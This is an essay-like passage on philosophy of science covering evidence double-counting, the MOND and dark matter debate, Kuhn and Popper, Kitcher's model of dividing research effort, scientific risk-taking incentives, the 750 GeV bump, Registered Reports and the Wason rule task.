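Feyerabend's reply is fair for a theory that is only a few months old. But the distinction between developing a theory and believing it removes much of the conflict between him and the defenders of fit, because his best argument is about which theories to develop and Quine and Ullian's is about which to believe. A physicist can use the molecular theory to look for problems with the second law without believing in molecules.

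### Counting the evidence once

A hypothesis can contradict an established theory without contradicting the evidence for that theory. Geologists overlooked this when they complained that accepting continental drift would mean starting their science again. The rocks and fossils would have remained as good evidence as before. The evidence for an established theory counts against a new hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes that evidence less probable.

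It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an astronomer thinks that, apart from one large body of evidence, the odds on a new theory against the accepted one are 1 to 4. That evidence is a hundred times more probable on the accepted theory, so the odds should fall to 1 to 400. If she starts at 1 to 400 because that evidence supports the accepted theory, and then multiplies by 1/100 for the same evidence, she counts it twice and ends at 1 to 40,000. A committee can make the same mistake if one referee marks a proposal down for contradicting accepted theory and another marks it down for contradicting the data that support it.

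### Gravity at the edges of galaxies

A current dispute about gravity shows how hard it can be to distinguish these things. Stars and gas in the outer parts of spiral galaxies orbit faster than Newton's law predicts from the matter astronomers can see. Most astronomers infer that the galaxies also contain unseen "dark" matter, much as Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from the path of Uranus. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law instead. His proposal, modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), keeps Newton's law where the Newtonian acceleration g is well above a constant a₀, about 1.2 × 10^−10 metres per second squared. Where g is far below a₀, the true acceleration is √(g × a₀), which is larger than g.

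At a distance r from a mass M, Newton's g is GM/r², where G is the constant in his law of gravity. A body moving in a circle at speed v has an acceleration of v²/r. Far from the centre of a galaxy, therefore,

v²/r = √(GM × a₀) / r, and so v⁴ = GM × a₀.

The distance cancels out, so the speed should stay the same farther out, as it roughly does in many galaxies. A galaxy with a sixteenth of the mass should rotate half as fast. The Sun gives even Neptune an acceleration about 55,000 times a₀, so MOND keeps Newton's successful predictions for the planets, as Post's rule requires.

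Milgrom also predicted that faint, spread-out galaxies, where g is low everywhere, would depart strongly from Newton's law and still obey the same rule linking speed and mass. Observations in the 1990s matched this prediction. In 2016 the astronomer Stacy McGaugh used MOND to predict that the speeds of stars in Crater II, a dwarf galaxy near the Milky Way, would have a spread of only about 2.1 kilometres per second. Other astronomers then measured 2.7, which is within the prediction's margin of error. These were risky predictions in Popper's sense. Astronomers who accept dark matter can try to explain such results by how each galaxy formed, but that gives them more quantities to adjust.

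MOND does worse on larger scales. Even with Milgrom's law, clusters of galaxies seem to need about twice as much mass as astronomers can see. The Bullet Cluster consists of two clusters that have passed through each other. The collision slowed down the hot gas that makes up most of its visible matter, while the galaxies kept going. Light from more distant galaxies bends most strongly around the cluster's own galaxies, as one would expect if dark matter had kept going with them.

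MOND also conflicts with accepted cosmology, in which there is about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. The radiation left over from the early universe is slightly uneven, and a graph of how uneven it is at different angular sizes has a series of peaks. In 1999 McGaugh predicted that the second peak would be low if there were no dark matter, and it was. The third should have been lower still on the same assumption, but satellite measurements showed it was about as high as the second, and accepted cosmology fits both peaks.

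Milgrom's formula alone implies nothing about these peaks, because it modifies Newton's theory, not Einstein's. Jacob Bekenstein proposed a relativistic version in 2004, in which gravitational waves and light generally travel at different speeds. But in 2017 both reached Earth from a collision of neutron stars within two seconds of each other, after travelling for about 130 million years. Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a version in 2021 that passes this test and also fits the peaks, using an additional field that behaves very much like dark matter in the early universe.

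An astronomer can count the peaks as evidence against any version of MOND that fails to reproduce them. But the peaks are a large part of the reason for accepting the standard cosmology, so she should not then lower her confidence in MOND again for contradicting that cosmology. The peaks are not evidence against the 2021 version, which reproduces them, although its added field makes it less simple and gives it more room to fit the data. If her confidence that Newton's law holds at very low accelerations comes only from the planets, it should be modest, because their accelerations are tens of thousands of times greater.

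Astronomers have recently looked for a test that does not depend on cosmology. If two Sun-like stars are more than about 7,000 times as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, each accelerates the other by less than a₀. A region that small should contain too little dark matter to affect their motion. In 2023 Kyu-Hyun Chae and Xavier Hernandez, working separately with data from the Gaia satellite, reported that such pairs move faster than Newton's law allows, by roughly the amount MOND implies. Indranil Banik and colleagues also used Gaia data but found that the pairs obey Newton's law. The two sides disagree about which pairs to include and how to allow for those with a hidden third star, whose pull would also increase the speeds.

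The dispute continued in 2025, when Chae reported the effect again with a more detailed method. Harry Desmond, Aurélien Hees and Benoit Famaey had found in 2024 that the most studied versions of MOND, if adjusted to fit galaxies, predict a larger disturbance of Saturn's orbit than measurements from the Cassini spacecraft allow. The European Space Agency scheduled a larger release of Gaia data for December 2026, which should help astronomers identify the hidden third stars.

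## How much risk should scientists take?

Most astronomers use the accepted theory of gravity throughout their careers without trying to refute it. Thomas Kuhn thought nearly all scientists work this way, and that Popper had described all of science in terms that fit only its rare revolutions. *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) collects the papers from a 1965 London symposium at which Kuhn put this objection to Popper.

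### Solving puzzles

Kuhn called working out the details of an accepted framework "normal science". A chemist may guess that an unknown sample contains the salt of a rare earth, and then test the guess. If she is wrong, her colleagues will blame her, not chemistry. In such work, Kuhn wrote, it is "the individual scientist rather than current theory which is tested". Tests that put a major theory at risk, like the 1919 eclipse expeditions, usually happen only when a field is in crisis or has a serious rival theory.

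Kuhn added that normal science is how scientists find out where a theory might fail. The discovery of Mercury's extra motion supports him. Astronomers noticed it only because they had spent decades working out exactly what Newton's theory implied for each planet.

Popper admitted that he had been only dimly aware of the distinction between normal and revolutionary science, and he thanked Kuhn for it. But he thought the normal scientist was "a person one ought to be sorry for", who had learned to apply a technique without asking why it works. He also denied that the scientists history remembers were typically like this. His example was Ludwig Boltzmann, who largely followed Maxwell and started no revolution, yet fought the scientific fashion of his day. Popper also argued that not every field has one ruling framework, since atomic and continuous theories of matter had competed since antiquity.

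The historian L. Pearce Williams told the symposium that neither man had enough evidence. Michael Faraday's papers on electricity from the 1830s look like puzzle-solving, but his diary and letters show that he had been testing fundamental ideas about matter and force since 1821. But the scientists who mapped the spectra of the elements between 1870 and 1900 refuted very little, and it would be odd to say they were not doing science.

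In his reply to his critics, Kuhn considered cases where scientists have to choose between theories and even the most careful judgement may be wrong. If they all followed the same rule, they would all make the same choice. It may therefore be vital that they disagree, he wrote, for "How else could the group as a whole hedge its bets?" On this view, we should ask how a community should divide its effort as well as how bold each scientist should be.

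### A hundred chemists and two methods

Kitcher (1990) worked out Kuhn's suggestion mathematically in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. He imagined that in April 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston over Lavoisier's chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, and that one experiment then reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch to Lavoisier's at once, which nobody in charge of chemistry would want.

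His simplest model concerns chemists who want to discover the structure of a molecule and have two methods to choose from. The chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance of success with unlimited workers and k determines how quickly extra workers help. The first few people make a large difference, and later ones add less and less.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 0.6 for the first method and 0.3 for the second, and k is 0.05 for both (the numbers are invented). Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the chance that one of them succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

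| Chemists on each method | Chance from the first | Chance from the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.596 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.593 | 0.118 | 0.71 |
| 72 and 28 | 0.584 | 0.226 | 0.81 |
| 57 and 43 | 0.565 | 0.265 | 0.83 |

Moving ten chemists to the worse method does almost no harm to work on the better one, which already has more people than can usefully work on it. The best division is 57 to 43. But if each chemist chose the more promising method without considering what the others were doing, nobody would work on the worse one.

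Kitcher then supposes that the chemists want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all hundred use the first method, each has a chance of about 0.006. Someone who switches alone has a chance of about 0.015, because nobody else would be using the second method. Others follow her until 72 are using the first method and 28 the second, at which point nobody can gain by switching. The chance that somebody finds the structure is then 0.81, so ambitious chemists do nearly as well as a wise planner could. Kuhn had mentioned assigning scientists to theories by calculation only to show how absurd the idea was, but in Kitcher's model the chemists divide themselves between the methods without anyone assigning them.

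The result depends on several assumptions. If the methods succeeded or failed independently, the chance for the 57-to-43 split would be 0.68, a much smaller improvement on 0.60. A method may also need many people before it has much chance of success. Suppose each method reaches its full chance only with 40 workers, and the first few contribute very little. Under another of Kitcher's formulas, a chemist who switches alone then has a chance of only about 0.0006, so she stays where she is. If a laboratory director moves 20 people at once, each has a chance of 0.0075, better than the 0.006 they had before. Kitcher concludes that a little local autocracy can help a community try something new.

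The model's least realistic assumption is that everyone knows how promising each method is. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised the model, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Weisberg prefers to compare research approaches to points on a landscape whose heights scientists learn only by exploring.

### Pursuing a theory and accepting it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, with important ones counting for more, but may pursue a theory they do not yet accept if it is solving problems quickly. Suppose an established theory has solved a hundred problems, two of them in the past decade, and a newer rival has solved ten, eight of them in that decade. Laudan would accept the first and regard the second as worth working on. One of his examples was John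 Dalton's atomic theory, which interested chemists in the early nineteenth century more for its promise than for what it had achieved.

Kitcher objects that this does not explain why an individual who wants true beliefs should work on the less probable theory. Developing a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods. In his view, the choice makes sense only for someone who knows that others in their community are working on the more probable one.

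Kitcher's objection is too strict. A doctor in 1954 had good reason to try a silver stain whatever other doctors were doing, because the test was cheap and the answer mattered. The objection is stronger for a theory that takes years to develop before anyone can test it. Laudan's rule also has a weakness, because a theory can solve problems quickly when the problems are easy or not real.

### Why scientists may take too few risks

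Ambition will not always spread scientists well across different methods. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) uses computer simulations to challenge the assumption that science is most efficient when scientists are left to themselves. The simulated scientists choose between methods much as a gambler chooses between slot machines. Because they learn from one another's results, each would prefer that someone else try the unpopular methods.

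In an invented example, ten scientists share their results. A new method has a 5% chance of being an improvement worth 10 units of output to each of them, but the scientist who tries it loses 1 unit. She can expect to gain 0.5 and lose 1, so she doesn't try it, even though the group as a whole could expect to gain 5 and lose 1. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that encouraging unpopular, risky work would sometimes improve science.

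Gross and Bergstrom (2024) offer another explanation, using an economic model in which nobody can observe how hard a scientist works or how risky her project is. If a project fails, others can't tell whether she was unlucky or lazy. Rewarding only results encourages her to work hard, but also to choose a project that is sure to produce something. Bergstrom told FQxI's *Risky Business* that scientists who govern themselves "won't choose the reward scheme that makes science most efficient".

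There is some evidence that reviewers avoid novelty. In a study published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues asked 142 researchers at a leading medical school to score 15 research proposals each. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had not appeared together in earlier papers. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Some of those proposals may have been worse, so this does not prove prejudice against novelty.

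Novel research seems to be riskier than other research, and its successes can take longer to show up in citations. In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined research articles published in 2001 and called a paper novel if it cited pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1%, but their citation counts varied more, and they were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years. A funder who judges scientists by recent citations will therefore undervalue such work. But a new combination of journals is only a rough sign of a bold hypothesis, and people may cite a paper often because it is useful or even because it is wrong.

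Complete novelty does not seem to be the best policy either. In 2013, Brian Uzzi and colleagues studied 17.9 million papers and found that those combining mostly conventional sources with a few unusual ones were twice as likely as others to be highly cited. This fits the view that successful new ideas usually keep most of what came before.

Funders can change how much risk scientists take. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The Hughes scientists published more papers that were highly cited, and also more flops. However, the institute may have chosen scientists who were already more willing to take risks.

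Franzoni and Stephan cite a common argument for public funding, which is that private companies invest too little in risky research because others share the benefits and the returns take years. Some scientists do take risks, however. *Exploit or Explore* studied how a group of large laboratories chose between safe projects and ones that would teach them more. The laboratories' choices fitted a rule that adds a bonus to a project's expected payoff when its prospects are uncertain, and the estimates suggest they explored extensively.

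### Five hundred papers about a bump

In December 2015 two teams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, reported slightly more pairs of photons at an energy of 750 GeV than they expected. A new particle about six times as heavy as the Higgs boson could have produced them. Physics Today's *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data* (2016) gives the excess as 3.6 standard deviations for ATLAS and 2.6 for CMS. Allowing for all the energies at which an excess could have appeared reduced the ATLAS figure to about 2.

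Theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain the bump. CERN's *ICHEP 2016* (2016) mentions more than 400. The physicist Matthew Buckley counted over 350 with "diphoton" or "750" in the title and thought the total was probably above 500. The bump turned out to be a random fluctuation. In August 2016 the teams announced that it had not reappeared in nearly four times as much new data.

A hypothesis can be bold in Popper's sense without being risky for the scientist who proposes it. The explanations that relied on a new particle at 750 GeV were falsifiable, and collider data refuted them within eight months. They were also improbable, if only because many of them contradicted one another. Yet the physicists who proposed them risked very little, because they could write a paper quickly and others would cite it whether or not the particle existed.

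Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, attributes such surges mainly to interest in physics but partly to the importance of citation counts for careers. He assumed that interest falls off steadily, with the number of new papers on day t proportional to 1/t, so the total keeps growing, but ever more slowly. This pattern fitted nine episodes reasonably well, including the response to OPERA's neutrinos. Using the first fifty days of papers on the 750 GeV bump, he forecast a total of about 304 by September 2016, far fewer than the later counts.

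The physics blog Resonaances' *After the hangover* (2016) defends the theorists. It says they had waited thirty years for a clue to physics beyond the accepted theory, the measurement was simple, both teams saw something, and it was "trivial to write down a model fitting the data". Physics Today disputes that last point, saying theorists had to work hard to fit the particle into a consistent picture.

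If fitting the bump was as easy as Resonaances says, the models deserve little credit for doing it. They were more useful when they implied something further that experimenters could check. For example, a particle that decays into two photons should also sometimes decay into a photon and a Z boson. CMS looked for such pairs and found no excess. It was reasonable for some theorists to work out these consequences before the new data arrived, but it is hard to see why several hundred papers were needed.

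### Hypotheses that nearly always succeed

Psychologists seem to take too little risk, since their published hypotheses hardly ever fail. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis with all 71 Registered Reports that psychologists had published by November 2018. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan of a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

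The ordinary figure is too high to be a fair record of all the tests psychologists ran. Even if every hypothesis they tested were true, studies with 80% power would succeed only 80% of the time. With the same power and a false-positive rate of 5%, we would expect a 44% success rate if about half the hypotheses were true. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible explanation for the gap is that Registered Reports reduce selective publication, false positives or both.

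The two groups of papers also differed in other ways. More than half the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, often because somebody doubted them. But even among those that tested new hypotheses, only half found support. Researchers may also choose this format when they are unsure what they will find. In 2019 Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz looked at preregistered studies more broadly and found a smaller gap, with 64% positive results against 79% for other studies. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each Registered Report closely with ordinary papers to try to make the comparison fairer, and noted that there was still relatively little evidence about whether the format reduces bias as intended.

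A journal that agrees in advance to publish failures removes much of the scientist's risk without making the hypothesis any harder to refute. Popper should have welcomed this, because it frees scientists to run severe tests.

### Is it best to look for refutations?

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each fitted. They were to announce the rule once they felt sure. Many guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, which always fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students got it right the first time. The others needed to try a set that their guess ruled out, such as 1, 2, 3, to discover their mistake. The experiment became a standard example of people failing to test their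 ideas as Popper advised.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that the students' strategy is often good. It failed here because their guess was narrower than the true rule, so every set that fitted the guess also fitted the rule. If the guess had been "any increasing numbers" and the rule "numbers that go up by two", only sets that fitted the guess could have exposed the error.

Usually a guess is partly right. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 plant species in a region are poisonous, and that a botanist's hypothesis also picks out 50, of which 30 really are poisonous. If she tests a species on her list, she has a 20 in 50 chance of finding a mistake, or 40%. If she tests one that is not on her list, the chance is 20 in 950, or about 2%. In general, when the hypothesis picks out as many cases as the truth does,

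chance of an error on the list / chance of an error off it = (1 − P(H)) / P(H),

where P(H) is here the proportion of all cases that the hypothesis picks out. Testing cases where the hypothesis implies a "yes" is therefore the better way to find errors whenever that proportion is below one half. This assumes that both kinds of test cost the same.

Popper could have accepted this result, because looking for a predicted success is different from protecting a hypothesis against failure. The eclipse expeditions looked for the shift in star positions that Einstein's theory predicted, and they could have refuted the theory by not finding it.

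In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021) used simulations to test several strategies for choosing observations. They created artificial worlds in which some measurable properties were related to others. Simulated scientists made observations, shared them, and fitted theories to them. Each theory was a small neural network. Some scientists chose new observations close to ones their theories explained badly, which represented falsification in the model. Other groups looked close to observations their theories explained well, where two scientists' theories disagreed, or as far as possible from earlier observations. The last group chose at random.

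After 9,060 simulations, Dubova and colleagues compared the theories' error on the observations the scientists had collected with their error on the whole artificial world. The table shows the average error relative to random choice, so a negative figure means a better fit than random choice gave.

| Strategy | Error on collected observations | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
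| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

The scientists who chose experiments at random ended up with the most accurate theories, although it seemed to them that they were doing badly. Those who tried to falsify their theories did better than those who tried to confirm them, but both groups kept returning to a narrow part of the world that was easy to explain. Theory-guided experiments were still not the better choice when the scientists had fewer observations or started with good theories.

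These results are a useful warning against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of experiments, but they are weak evidence against Popper. The model scores a theory by its average accuracy across the world, and random observations are a fair sample of that world. The model also lists in advance what to measure. Its version of falsification stays close to known failures, whereas Popper wanted scientists to deduce new predictions, often about things nobody had thought of observing. An astronomer observing random stars at random times, for example, would almost never have photographed one beside an eclipsed Sun.

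*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) extended the model with 2,301 further simulations of how scientists copy one another's theories. The simulated scientists judged a theory only by how well it fitted observations already made, since nobody has direct access to the truth. Communities that strongly preferred to copy apparently successful theories eliminated poor ones efficiently. But they also explored fewer alternatives, failed to find better theories and overestimated their own theories more. When the scientists adjusted whom they copied to make their theories look as successful as possible, the theories became less accurate.

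This is a problem for Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists, who divided their effort well because they knew how promising each method was. Suppose they wrongly estimated the second method's best chance of success at 0.05 instead of 0.3, because hardly anyone had tried it. A chemist who considered switching alone would then expect about a 0.0024 chance of winning the prize, less than the 0.006 she already had. All hundred would therefore stay with the first method.
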